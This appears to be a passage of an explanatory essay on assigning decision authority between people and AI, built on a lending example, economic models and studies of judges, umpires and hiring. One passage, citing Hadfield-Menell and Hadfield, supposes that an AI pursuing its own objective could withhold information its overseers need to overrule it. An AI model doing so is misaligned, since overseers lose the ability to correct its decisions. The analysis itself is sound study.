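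The comparison of lenient and strict officers doesn't show how well an AI would decide alone. In the example, the AI only adds refusals to those the lenient officer has already made, so the winner is a lenient officer followed by an AI. An AI working alone would approve some of the firms the officer refused, and if he had good private reasons for refusing them, it would do worse than the example suggests.

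The method also fails for cases that everyone decides the same way. If no officer ever lends to firms with a recent bankruptcy, the lender has no loan outcomes for such firms, however many officers it compares. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes training the algorithm to copy the experts' decisions where they are consistent, which makes sense if they agree because of expertise rather than shared prejudice.

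Judges may also have aims that the algorithm's target leaves out. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, objects that Kleinberg and colleagues pooled all the judges' decisions. In his analysis, their conclusions about the judges follow only if all judges have the same preferences and private information, and if their preferences do not depend on who the defendant is. A judge who is lenient with young defendants on principle would look like one who misjudges their risk.

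### Finding mistakes that preferences cannot explain

Rambachan developed a test that allows for such differences. He first proved that identifying prediction mistakes requires some assumptions. If every recorded fact about a defendant might affect how much the judge wants to release him, or if detained defendants might have behaved in any way if released, then any pattern of decisions can be justified by some preference or private information. The analyst therefore has to specify which facts may affect the judge's preferences and find limits on how detained defendants could have behaved.

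For the lender, suppose the only such fact is loan size. Among loans of the same size, the analyst looks at how an officer treats the applications the AI rates safest and those it rates riskiest.

- In the safest tenth, he approves 80 of 100 firms, and 2 of them default. A lenient colleague who receives similar applications approves 98 of 100, and 3 default. Even if both firms the colleague refused would have defaulted, only 5 firms in 100 are bad risks. So at most 3 of the 20 firms the officer refused would have defaulted, or 15%.
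- In the riskiest tenth, he approves some firms, and 25% of them default.

The officer showed that he accepts a default risk of at least 25% when he approved the risky firms, but he also refused the safe ones, whose risk was only 15%. No single view of what a default costs can explain both decisions. Private information doesn't justify them either, because if he had used it well, the firms he refused would have been riskier than the ones he approved.

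In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) applied the test to the 25 judges with the most cases in their New York sample, who decided 243,118 cases between 2008 and 2013. They predicted each defendant's chance of failing to appear in court, and allowed the judges' preferences to depend on no defendant characteristics, on race, on race and age, or on race and whether the charge was a felony. After correcting for the number of tests, they found that 20% to 32% of the judges (five to eight of the 25) made systematic mistakes. The result was similar when, instead of using the comparison with lenient judges, they assumed a limit on how many times riskier detained defendants could be than released ones.

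The judges who failed the test did not distinguish enough between low-risk and high-risk defendants. Their clearest mistakes were all in the two safest and two riskiest tenths of cases. When Rambachan and Ludwig tested only the cases in between, every judge passed. Rambachan measures social welfare by weighing failures to appear against detentions. He estimates that automating decisions only where judges made these mistakes never lowered social welfare and improved its worst-case value by up to 20%. Replacing the judges entirely could lower it by up to 25%, depending on the weights.

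The result depends on which facts the test allows to affect judges' preferences. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of family circumstances, which judges may learn about in court but the data do not record. If judges are reluctant to detain married defendants, and married defendants are also more likely to miss court, the judges could fail the test without misjudging any risk. The 20% is a minimum in another sense, because a judge can make mistakes and still pass the test. New York also changed its bail rules substantially in 2019.

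### Measuring overrides

The judges in the New York data decided without the algorithm under study. In many organisations, people now see an algorithm's recommendation and can override it. They may do so because they know more than the algorithm, because they predict less accurately, or because they want to approve more people than the system's designers intended.

To separate these, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, they asked how many of the 85% with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been arrested again. A judge who follows the algorithm's ranking but prefers a higher release rate does exactly as well as the algorithm on this measure.

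The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges saw risk scores and a recommendation, which they overrode in 18% of cases, including more than half of those where it recommended detention. To estimate what detained defendants would have done if released, the researchers took everyone below a given risk score and plotted the misconduct rate among each judge's defendants against the judge's release rate. They then extended the line to a release rate of 100%.

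They estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. They also estimated that 69% of the judges would have done better by releasing the same number of people at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The better and worse judges used the recorded facts in much the same way and overrode the algorithm about equally often, so the difference probably lies in how they used private information. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money problems, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

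The 69% figure is much less certain than the 90%. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 100%. The results also rely heavily on the random assignment of judges. Without it, the researchers could say only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The results depend less on extending the line. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best case for the judges beyond that, the share was still 87%.

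A lender should be careful about applying the 90% to its loan officers. These judges usually decided before the hearing, from a written report. The report included some facts that the algorithm did not use, such as homelessness or signs of mental illness. Hearings generally lasted under five minutes, so the judges had little chance to learn anything more. A loan officer who has spent a morning in the workshop has had more chance to learn things that a written report leaves out. The law also gave the judges a single aim, preventing misconduct while releasing most people, whereas a lender has several.

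A few judges beat the algorithm, which suggests giving authority only to the best officers, but they are hard to identify. Skill did persist, in that judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second. However, the judges decided an average of about 610 cases each, which was generally too few to rate any one of them reliably. A small lender whose officers each handle 80 loans a year would need a long time to identify its best ones.

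### Randomising the recommendation

An organisation that can run an experiment needs fewer assumptions. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024, published in PNAS in 2025). A judge deciding whether to require cash bail received a risk assessment tool's recommendation in about half of 1,891 cases, chosen at random.

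Randomisation deals with the missing outcomes. Suppose a lender has 2,000 applications and shows its officers the AI's recommendation on 1,000 of them, chosen at random. Both groups should contain about the same number of sound borrowers, so if the officers approve 15 more sound borrowers with the AI, they must also refuse about 15 fewer sound ones. The lender can work this out without knowing which of the refused applicants were sound.

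| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 600 | 620 | +20 |
| Approved and repaid | 545 | 560 | +15 |
| Approved and defaulted | 55 | 60 | +5 |
| Sound borrowers refused | unknown | unknown | −15 |

In this example, the AI reduces mistakes by 10, but the lender is $300,000 worse off because the 5 extra defaults cost $450,000 and the 15 extra sound loans earn only $150,000. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore allow the two kinds of error to have different weights and work out for which weights one arrangement can be shown to be better.

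In Dane County, the tool's recommendation slightly increased the judge's agreement with the tool, by 5.6 points, but did not change the judge's error rate. No case in the trial left the decision to the tool alone, so the researchers could calculate only a range for how often it would err. That range was narrow enough to show that the tool alone made significantly more errors than the judge in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime. It too often recommended cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble. A large language model deciding alone also did worse than the judge.

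This appears to contradict the studies in which algorithms beat most judges, but the studies differ in the judges, the tools and the definition of a correct decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as correct if it fits what the defendant would have done without cash bail, and they let the judge and the tool impose bail at different rates. Angelova and colleagues hold the release rate fixed. A tool that ranks defendants well by risk but recommends bail too readily could therefore do worse than judges in the first comparison, which uses Wisconsin data, and better in the second.

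The tools are also old. The Wisconsin tool calculates its scores from nine factors about criminal history and age, Kleinberg and colleagues used decision trees, and the language model dates from 2024 or earlier. The results are poor evidence of how today's models would compare with today's judges or loan officers, although the same methods would work for testing a current model.

### Signs of an unsound comparison

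Someone checking a claim that the AI or the human decides better can look for the following problems.

- The two sides approve different numbers of applicants. An AI that approves only the 300 safest-looking firms will usually have a lower default rate than officers who approve 600, even if it ranks firms no better than they do.
- The claim rests on one accuracy figure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians alone, with AI, and with an AI that withheld predictions likely to be wrong. Withholding them reduced the harm from bad advice overall but increased false negatives, meaning missed cases. In that study the clinicians also did the cases without AI first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison with no AI.
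- The answer key is somebody's opinion. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which examines language models deciding insurance claims, could not produce a credible key of correct choices, because the key would depend on which experts its makers asked.
- One side has information it would not have in practice, or lacks information it would. Officers who judge from files alone have lost the visit, and an AI tested on old applications may have seen accounts that the firm filed after the decision.
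- The officers' record comes from a period when they had the final say. If they expect the AI to decide, they may visit fewer workshops, and their old results will then overstate what they can add.

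## Choosing who decides when the human must work to be informed

A loan officer may visit fewer workshops once the AI has the final say, so the lender can't simply give authority to whichever side chooses better today. Athey and colleagues (2020) use a model to work out when the loss of his effort is large enough to justify leaving him in charge, even if the AI has exactly the same goals as the lender.

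### The model

The payoffs are those of Aghion and Tirole's model. The choices here are three ways to structure a loan and the neutral option of refusing it.

| Option | Payoff to the lender | Payoff to the officer |
|---|---|---|
| The officer's favourite loan | αB | b |
| The lender's favourite loan | B | βb |
| A bad loan | a large loss | a large loss |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |

As before, both sides would rather refuse than pick blindly. For this to hold when B is $10,000, α is 0.9 and each loan is equally likely to be picked, the bad loan has to lose the lender more than $19,000, which a default easily does.

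Events then happen in a fixed order.

1. The lender gives formal authority to the officer (human authority) or to the AI (AI authority).
2. The officer chooses his effort e, which costs him g(e).
3. Whichever side lacks authority reports what it has learned. It can leave things out, but the other side can verify whatever it does report.
4. The side with authority chooses.

With probability E, the AI learns what the loans are worth and picks or recommends the one the lender prefers most. The officer knows E, but he chooses his effort without knowing whether the AI will succeed on this application.

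| | Lender's expected payoff | Officer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Human authority | eαB + (1 − e)EB | eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e) |
| AI authority | EB + (1 − E)eαB | Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e) |

The lender's payoffs have the same form as with a human superior, but the AI has no effort to save. The lender can therefore gain from moving the right to decide from the AI to the officer only if this makes the officer work harder.

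### Why the officer works less under AI authority

The officer's incentives are the same as under a human superior. If the AI has failed, his knowledge raises his payoff from zero to b, whoever has authority. If the AI has succeeded, his knowledge helps him only when he has authority, because he can replace the AI's choice with his own favourite and raise his payoff from βb to b.

He keeps adding effort until the cost of a little more equals the expected gain, so his effort satisfies

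- g′(e) = (1 − βE)b under human authority;
- g′(e) = (1 − E)b under AI authority.

The officer therefore never works harder when the AI has authority than when he has the final say. Athey and colleagues describe the danger as falling "asleep at the wheel". The AI also crowds out some of his effort when he has the final say, because he can fall back on its recommendation. Without the AI, he would gain the full b by learning.

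### A worked comparison

Suppose α is 0.9, β is 0.3 and E is 0.3. The officer's favourite loan is nearly as good for the lender as the best one, but he gets much less out of the lender's favourite, perhaps because a smaller loan earns him a smaller bonus. Suppose also that B and b both equal 1 and effort costs e²/2, so that g′(e) = e. His effort is then 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91 under human authority and 1 − 0.3 = 0.70 under AI authority.

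| | Human authority | AI authority |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the officer learns (e) | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Lender's favourite loan goes out | 2.7% | 30% |
| Officer's favourite loan goes out | 91% | 49% |
| Neither side knows anything, so no loan | 6.3% | 21% |
| Lender's payoff | 0.846 | 0.741 |

If B is $10,000, the lender earns $8,460 per application when the officer decides and $7,410 when the AI does. The lender gets its favourite loan far more often when the AI decides, but that loan is only $1,000 better than the officer's favourite. Giving the AI authority also more than triples the share of applications on which nobody has learned anything, and the lender forgoes at least $9,000 on each of those. In Miller's account of the model, Athey says that a firm might leave people in charge even where the AI decides better, because doing so "motivates them to pay attention".

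A lender that took the officer's effort as fixed would reach the opposite conclusion. With effort fixed, moving authority to the AI changes the outcome only when both sides are informed. The lender's favourite then replaces the officer's, a gain of eE(1 − α)B. Suppose the lender measures its officers while they have the final say and finds that they learn what they need 91% of the time. It would predict that AI authority would raise its payoff by $273, to $8,733, but the change would actually reduce its payoff by $1,050.

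### The condition for AI authority

With this cost of effort, AI authority is at least as good for the lender if

E + (1 − E)²α ≥ (1 − βE)α + βE².

The left side is the lender's payoff under AI authority with effort 1 − E, and the right side is its payoff under human authority with effort 1 − βE. Collecting the terms in α gives E(1 − βE) ≥ αE(2 − β − E), and dividing by E gives

α ≤ (1 − βE) / (2 − β − E).

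With β and E both at 0.3, the limit is 0.91 / 1.4 = 0.65. The officer's α of 0.9 is well above it, so he should decide. This condition does not depend on the cost of effort. Doubling that cost would halve the officer's effort to learn under both arrangements, which would halve the advantage of human authority but not reverse it.

Athey and colleagues also give a condition that holds for other effort costs. As long as E is below α, the AI should decide if

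(effort under human authority) / (effort under AI authority) ≤ (1 − E) / (1 − E/α).

In the example the right side is 1.05. The officer should keep the final say if having it makes him over 5% more likely to find out what he needs to know, and here it makes him 30% more likely. A lender can use this version without knowing β or anything about the officer's costs. It could give the AI authority in a few branches, leave the officers in charge in others, and compare how often the officers find information that settles the case.

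The 2020 working paper gives a different condition for the quadratic case, under which the AI should decide whenever αβ is at most 1. Since neither share can exceed 1, the AI would always decide, which contradicts the example. The general condition is correct, but the paper inverts the ratio of efforts when it substitutes particular effort levels. The same error affects its remark about how strongly effort responds to incentives. By the paper's own effort conditions, the case for giving the AI authority is stronger when the officer's effort responds little to incentives, because the lender then loses little by overruling him.

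### How much depends on the assumptions

The results above depend on the officer having to work before he knows whether the AI will succeed. That order is realistic for one of Athey and colleagues' examples, a self-driving long-haul truck, because the driver has to be watching the road before the truck meets roadworks it can't handle. A loan application can usually wait a few days, so the lender can run the AI first and send the officer only the applications it could not resolve. The officer then gains the full b by learning about each one. With the figures above, he would work until he was certain, and the lender would earn 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.93, more than under either arrangement in the table.

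When the AI goes first, AI authority is never worse for the lender in this model. The officer works equally hard on the unresolved applications whoever has authority, and AI authority gives the lender its preferred loan on the rest. So the argument for human authority applies mainly to work that can't wait for the AI's result, such as staying alert or getting to know a client over several years. It also applies where the AI can fail without detecting it. In the model, the AI either has complete information or detects that it has none, but a real system can write a fluent memo about accounts it has misread.

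Lenders face a verification problem because much of what an officer learns on a visit is hard to prove. An officer with the final say can act on his impression that the owner is hiding something, but under AI authority he has to put that impression into a form that the AI, or the people who run it, will accept. Suppose he can prove only half of his findings and the AI ignores the rest. Each hour of work is then worth half as much to him, so his effort falls from 0.70 to 0.35, and only half of what he learns has any effect. The lender's payoff under AI authority drops from $7,410 to about $4,100. The account managers Liberti studied in Argentina relied more on soft information after they gained independence, as this argument predicts.

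In the model, the lender can accept the officer's unproven reports because the officer never wants the bad loan. But an officer with a bonus for loan volume might want it, so accepting unproven reports isn't a full solution.

The officer's effort also depends on how capable he thinks the AI is, and he may be wrong. If he believes E is 0.6 when it is really 0.3, his effort under AI authority falls to 0.40 and the lender earns $5,520, which is $1,890 less than if he had known the true value. Under human authority the same mistake costs the lender only $540, because he doesn't much like the loans the AI recommends and still wants to find his own. Officers may base their beliefs on a vendor's presentation or a few impressive memos, and those beliefs can go out of date when the vendor updates the system. If officers have been overestimating the AI, the lender will probably get better work from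 them by showing them the AI's actual record.

### Paying for effort instead

The model holds pay fixed, so the lender can motivate the officer only through its choice of who decides and what kind of AI to use. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can accept an AI's recommendation or work out the answer himself, and who is rewarded for correct outcomes and penalised for wrong ones. The person may accept the recommendation even when he would be more accurate himself, because the improvement isn't worth the effort. Suppose an officer who studies a file is right 95% of the time and the AI is right 92% of the time. If he earns $100 more for a right decision than for a wrong one, studying the file earns him an extra $3 on average. If he would want at least $30 to do that work, he will do it only when the difference in pay is at least $1,000.

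Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes a related problem that researchers Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call the human-AI contracting paradox. The pay needed to keep people checking the AI's output rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable, because most of the output they review is already correct.

Paying only for what the officer adds can be much cheaper. In the first example, if his favourite loan is worth $1,000 to him, a bonus of about $430 for each loan made on his proposal after the AI has failed would be enough to make him learn everything under AI authority. The lender would then earn about $9,000 per application after paying the bonus. Under human authority, a bonus of $90 has the same effect on his effort, and the lender earns $8,910. AI authority is now slightly better for the lender, so the example favours human authority only if the lender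 can't pay for the officer's information directly. Lenders often have a good reason not to pay this way, since a bonus for each completed loan also rewards the officer for proposing bad ones.

### Whether the AI wants what the lender wants

Athey and colleagues assume that an informed AI picks the lender's favourite loan, though they acknowledge that the lender's aims are hard to define precisely enough for a machine. If the AI's choice were worth only 80% of B to the lender, with everything else unchanged, the lender would earn $600 less under AI authority but only $54 less under human authority, because the officer rarely needs the AI's suggestion. An error in the AI's objective therefore strengthens the case for giving the officer authority.

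The error could also affect what the AI reports. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, suggest using Aghion and Tirole's theory to treat both the human and the machine as strategic. A person can overrule a machine only if he has the information to do so, and a machine that pursues its own objective might have an incentive to withhold it. Athey and colleagues' machine also withholds information, but only for the lender's benefit. When the officer has the final say, it recommends the lender's favourite loan and doesn't reveal which loan the officer would prefer, because he would then choose it. A lender can't assume that an AI agent deciding what goes into the loan memo will also act in the lender's interest.

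### Tennis umpires and the fear of being overruled

Professional tennis provides evidence on whether people become careless when a machine can overrule them. In March 2006 the men's tour began to let players challenge line calls. Hawk-Eye, a camera system with an average error of 3.6 mm, decided the challenges. In *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) compared umpires' initial calls at 7 tournaments without Hawk-Eye review and 28 with it, from 2005 to 2008. Hawk-Eye had also recorded the ball at the earlier tournaments, so they could identify mistakes in both periods.

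Players did not challenge every mistake. Among balls landing within 100 mm of a line, review corrected 34% of the mistaken "in" calls and 22% of the mistaken "out" calls. An umpire who cared only about the final ruling would therefore have between a fifth and a third less reason to get the initial call right. With the quadratic cost of effort used above, his effort would fall by the same proportion.

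Almog and colleagues found no evidence that accuracy fell. The mistake rate on these balls had been 13.6%, and after adjusting for differences between matches it was 1.1 percentage points lower with review (standard error 0.8). There may have been no change, but an increase of much more than half a point is unlikely. The 2024 version presented the decrease as an improvement. The 2026 revision, which allows for similarities among calls at the same tournament, makes the weaker claim that accuracy did not get worse. The researchers could not observe effort directly.

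On shots other than serves, the mistake rate fell by 2.3 percentage points, though this estimate is also imprecise. On serves landing within 20 mm of the line, the rate rose by 7.3 points, from about 32%.

Umpires had also become more likely to call close balls in, doing so for 49.0% of balls within 20 mm of the line, compared with 42.8% before. A mistaken "out" call causes more trouble than a mistaken "in" call because it stops play, and if Hawk-Eye reverses it, the umpire has to decide in front of the crowd whether to replay the point or award it. Within a match, umpires whose calls had been reversed shifted away from the type of mistake they had just made, and the shift seemed larger when that mistake had wrongly stopped play.

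The model leaves out this dislike of being corrected, but it is easy to add. Suppose an umpire loses b when his mistake stands and s when the machine corrects it in public. If the machine catches a share E of his mistakes, avoiding one is worth (1 − E)b + Es to him, compared with b without review. He therefore tries at least as hard as before if public correction is at least as unpleasant as letting a wrong call stand (s ≥ b), a condition that seems plausible for an umpire in front of a full stadium.

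These reactions changed the value of the review system. Before review, umpires made 13.9 mistakes per 100 close calls. Corrections alone would have reduced that to 10.2, but the umpires also changed their own calls, and only 9.0 remained. The remaining mistakes were also of a different kind. Almog and colleagues calculate that if a mistaken "in" call is more than about four times as bad as a mistaken "out" call, a forecast that ignores the umpires' reactions overstates the value of review. For the lender in earlier examples, a default costs nine times as much as a lost client. If its officers reacted to AI review by approving more doubtful loans, the lender could make fewer mistakes and still gain less than it expected.

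Evidence from baseball is similar. Since 2026, players in the American major leagues have been able to challenge an umpire's call of a ball or a strike, and an automated system makes the binding ruling. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.1 million pitches from 2015 to 2026, along with the 8,447 challenges made by late August 2026, of which 54% succeeded. The strike zone umpires applied moved towards the machine's by more than the earlier trend would explain, while how consistently they applied it largely followed its existing trend. After the system overturned a call, umpires adjusted their calls near the same edge of the zone, but the adjustment often did not last until the next game. The league changed its definition of the strike zone in the same season, so the review system may not be the only cause.

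Neither sport provides an exact test of the model's comparison, because the umpires had no machine advising them before review began. The tennis tour also did not introduce review at random, and nearly all the tournaments without review took place before those with it. The researchers did not know which umpire made which call. When they looked only at tournaments observed both with and without review, the shift towards calling balls in was smaller and no longer statistically clear.

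There are also reasons to expect a loan officer to slacken more than an umpire. The officer has to decide whether to spend a morning driving to a workshop, whereas the umpire is already beside the court when the ball lands. The officer can often blame a reversal on the AI misreading the accounts, but an umpire can't easily blame Hawk-Eye, which is almost never wrong. Other people may also not notice when an AI replaces the officer's recommendation.

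A lender could change the last of these by having the officer record a recommendation and his reasons before he sees the AI's, and then reviewing the reversals with him and his manager. This would give the officer more reason to prepare, but the lender should check afterwards for both wrong approvals and wrong refusals. If an overturned refusal means apologising to an angry client and an overturned approval means only a note in the file, the officer will probably start approving more loans.

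## Giving the AI authority because the human agent has other aims

A loan officer may work hard but pursue his own aims. He may lend to friends, turn away immigrants who would have been profitable clients, or steer everyone towards the loan that pays him the largest bonus. In the model, each of these lowers α, the share of the lender's best payoff that the lender gets from the officer's favourite loan. Giving the AI the final say limits the damage, because the officer's favourite loan is then made only when the AI has failed to identify the lender's favourite. Athey and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who may want to discriminate by race or gender, but can also observe things about an applicant that the CV leaves out.

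### When the AI should always decide

If E is at least α, the lender does at least as well under AI authority, however much effort the officer makes.

- Under human authority the lender gets eαB + (1 − e)EB. This is a weighted average of αB and EB, so it can't exceed the larger of the two, which is EB.
- Under AI authority the lender gets EB + (1 − E)eαB. The second term can't be negative, so this is at least EB.

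Suppose α is 0.4 and the AI identifies the best loan half the time. An officer with the final say who always learned everything would earn the lender $4,000 per application. With the final say, the AI would earn the lender $5,000 even if the officer stopped working. The lender can therefore choose the AI without knowing how burdensome the officer finds effort or how he would respond to losing authority. The result also holds if the officer's favourite loans lose money, as long as the AI can refuse them.

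This condition is stricter than necessary. With β and E both at 0.3 and the same quadratic cost of effort as before, the lender's payoff per application depends on α as follows.

| α | Human authority | AI authority |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | $8,460 | $7,410 |
| 0.65 | $6,185 | $6,185 |
| 0.50 | $4,820 | $5,450 |
| 0.30 | $3,000 | $4,470 |

AI authority is better once α falls below 0.65, the limit calculated earlier. The two-line proof shows this only when α is 0.3 or lower. Between those values, the lender has to know something about the officer's effort to be sure that AI authority is better.

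### An AI with the wrong objective

The proof assumes that an informed AI picks the best loan for the lender. The case for AI authority is weaker if it doesn't. If the AI's choice yields only a share a of the best payoff, aE replaces E in both lines of the proof, and the condition becomes aE ≥ α. If the officer's own payoff from the AI's choice stays the same, the switch in the example moves from 0.65 to 0.65a.

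A poor objective can therefore cancel the benefit of overruling a biased officer. With α at 0.5 and a perfectly specified AI, the lender gains $630 per application by letting the AI decide. If a is 0.7, the switch falls to 0.455 and the officer should keep the final say, because the lender earns $4,739 when he decides and $4,550 when the AI does. (Athey and colleagues show that a lender might even want a biased AI for its effect on the officer's effort, which is a separate question.)

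An AI that is nearly always right can still have a low value of a. Suppose that, among the cases it treats as resolved, it picks the lender's favourite loan, worth $10,000, in 95% and a loan that defaults and costs $90,000 in the other 5%. Its choices are worth $5,000 on average, so a is only 0.5.

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers should expect such a gap. They compare an AI's objective to an employment contract, which almost never covers everything the employer cares about. People who draft contracts can't foresee every situation, leave things out to save effort, and omit whatever a court couldn't verify. Similarly, AI designers overlook side effects, run short of time, and have some aims that nobody knows how to turn into a training signal.

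People cope with incomplete contracts because law and custom fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays her only for moving boxes across a room. If a vase appears in her path, she walks round it, while a robot with the same reward knocks it over. Likewise, a loan officer on a volume bonus knows that he mustn't lend to a firm he suspects of laundering money, though his bonus scheme has no rule against it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wrote in 2018, mainly about systems that learn from a numerical reward. Today's language models have learned much about such norms from human writing, so an agent built on one is probably closer to a person in this respect. A credit model trained only to predict default within two years has not learned these norms.

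Lenders can give people the wrong objective too. Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, studied a high-cost lender in the United Kingdom that judged its loan examiners on short-run default. The lender assigned new applicants to examiners by blind rotation within each branch and nationality, so the researchers could compare marginal applicants, those whom a lenient examiner would approve and a strict one would refuse. If examiners treat two groups alike, marginal applicants from each should be equally profitable. But marginal immigrant applicants earned the lender £570 more in the long run than marginal native-born ones, nearly four times as much. Marginal older applicants earned it £347 more than younger ones. There was no such difference between women and men.

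When Dobbie and colleagues repeated the test with short-run default as the outcome, the bias against immigrants and older people disappeared. These borrowers were more likely to default early than others who were just as profitable in the long run, and examiners who wanted a good record avoided them, so prejudice may have had little to do with the bias. Giving authority to an AI trained on the same short-run measure would probably have preserved it. The researchers calculate that a model trained to predict long-run profit would remove the bias and earn over 21% more per applicant than the examiners did. That gain comes from both a better objective and better prediction, so it overstates what either would achieve alone.

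### An AI trained on the officers' own decisions

A common objection to giving AI authority is that it learns from the people it is supposed to correct. In *Thinking About AI Bias Like an Economist*, NERA's summary of an article on automated lending, the consultants Ling Ling Ang and Daniel Brown warn that automated lending tools can embed biases from earlier human decisions.

An AI that has learned to perfectly copy the officer picks his favourite loan, so a equals α, and the condition aE ≥ α fails unless the AI is perfectly reliable. In fact, it makes no difference who decides, because the same loan goes out whichever side identifies it. With α at 0.5 and E at 0.3, the officer's effort is 0.70 either way and the lender earns $3,950. The lender would earn $4,820 by leaving the same officer in charge and giving him advice from an AI that shared the lender's aims.

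How much bias an AI inherits depends on its training data. If the lender trains it to predict which applications officers approved, it learns their preferences directly. Favours that differ between officers, such as those for friends, may partly cancel out, but a prejudice that most officers share will remain. Training on repayment is safer, but officers influence those records too, because they decide who gets a loan and may give a struggling friend extra time that keeps his default off the books. Athey and colleagues suggest that an AI meant to replace people may need data from repeated experiments, while data shaped by past human decisions are more acceptable for an AI that only advises. Random test loans like those described earlier would supply experimental data.

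### Telling bias from private information

A lender needs to know why an officer keeps overriding the AI before it takes away his authority. Private information and bias both lead to more overrides, so the lender can't distinguish them by counting overrides, but loan results can help. If overrides reflect knowledge, officers who override more should make better loans than colleagues who see similar applications. If they make worse loans, some of the overrides must come from bias or mistaken beliefs. The comparison uses only loans the officers made, so the lender doesn't need to know how refused applicants would have done.

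In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) applied this reasoning to 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could still hire whomever they preferred. The data from after the test was introduced cover about 400,000 applicants, 91,000 hires and 445 managers.

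The main measure of a hire's quality was how long the worker stayed. Turnover was expensive because the firms paid for weeks of training and the median worker left after 99 days. Introducing the test lengthened stays by about a quarter, so the ratings contained useful information.

Hoffman and colleagues counted one exception for each better-rated applicant left unhired when a manager hired someone, so hiring one yellow applicant ahead of three greens counted as three exceptions. They divided the total by the most exceptions the manager could have made, given the applicants and the number of hires needed. This exception rate averaged 22%.

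Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with job stays about 6% shorter. The test also helped less where exceptions were common. It lengthened stays by about 26% at a location with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

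The researchers also looked at applicants whom managers had passed over and then hired in a later month. Among these applicants, greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and yellows about 12% longer. Greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that estimate is too imprecise to mean much. Data on output per hour, available for about a quarter of hires, showed no sign that managers were giving up length of stay to get more productive workers.

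One weakness is that the data include hires but not job offers. If every green applicant turned a manager down, he would appear to have overruled the test. The result held when the researchers looked only at applicant pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely.

The findings show that some exceptions were bad, but not that the firms should have banned exceptions, since a ban would also have stopped the good ones. The managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had few chances to learn from their mistakes, and the jobs were simple enough for a questionnaire to capture much of what mattered. Loan officers may have better reasons for their overrides. The method also can't distinguish prejudice from overconfidence, which matters because showing an officer his results may reduce overconfidence but probably not prejudice.

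The comparison can also miss bad overrides entirely, as it would have in the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, where the better and worse judges had similar override rates.

### Automating other parts of the work

Prejudice can also enter when someone collects information, and an organisation can give that stage to an AI while people still make the final decision. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested this arrangement with a company that recruits entry-level customer service workers in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, one with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. A human recruiter always reviewed the interview and a standardised test, then decided whether to make an offer. The main comparison between human and AI interviews covers 53,660 applications, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting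 Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems.

Of the applicants the AI interviewed, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those whom people interviewed, although recruiters at the company had expected the AI to do worse. Applicants the AI interviewed were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. In the latest version of the study, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive. They attribute the results to interviews that were more consistent across applicants but still responsive to each person's answers.

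In a survey, 3.30% of applicants in the AI group reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% in the human group. This measures how applicants felt, not whether women's chances of an offer became fairer. When the AI had done the interview, recruiters gave less weight to the interview score and more to the language test, perhaps because they had not met the applicant.

However, about 7% of AI interviews had technical problems, and 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI. Recruiters also needed about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as their own, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Jabarian and Henkel disclose that Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study ended.

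A lender could have an AI interview the manufacturer by phone and let the officer decide from the transcript. The officer could no longer coach a friend through the questions or cut a stranger's interview short. However, he could still refuse the stranger a loan, and nobody would see the idle machines because nobody would visit the factory.

Automating routine work can shift authority even if the AI never makes a decision. Dogan, Jacquillat and Yildirim (2021), in *Strategic Automation and Decision-making Authority*, model a firm with one division in a stable market and another whose market keeps changing. Suppose the lender has to set a single credit policy for a quiet home region and a mining region. Only the mining region's manager knows how far conditions there have moved, and he cares less about the home region's profit than head office does. He counts each dollar of it as w dollars,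 with w below 1. (Dogan and colleagues call this weight α.)

If head office sets the policy, it has to rely on a report from the regional manager that it can't verify. He reveals only a range that conditions fall within, and the range is wider when conditions are further from normal. If he sets the policy, he uses everything he knows but favours his own region.

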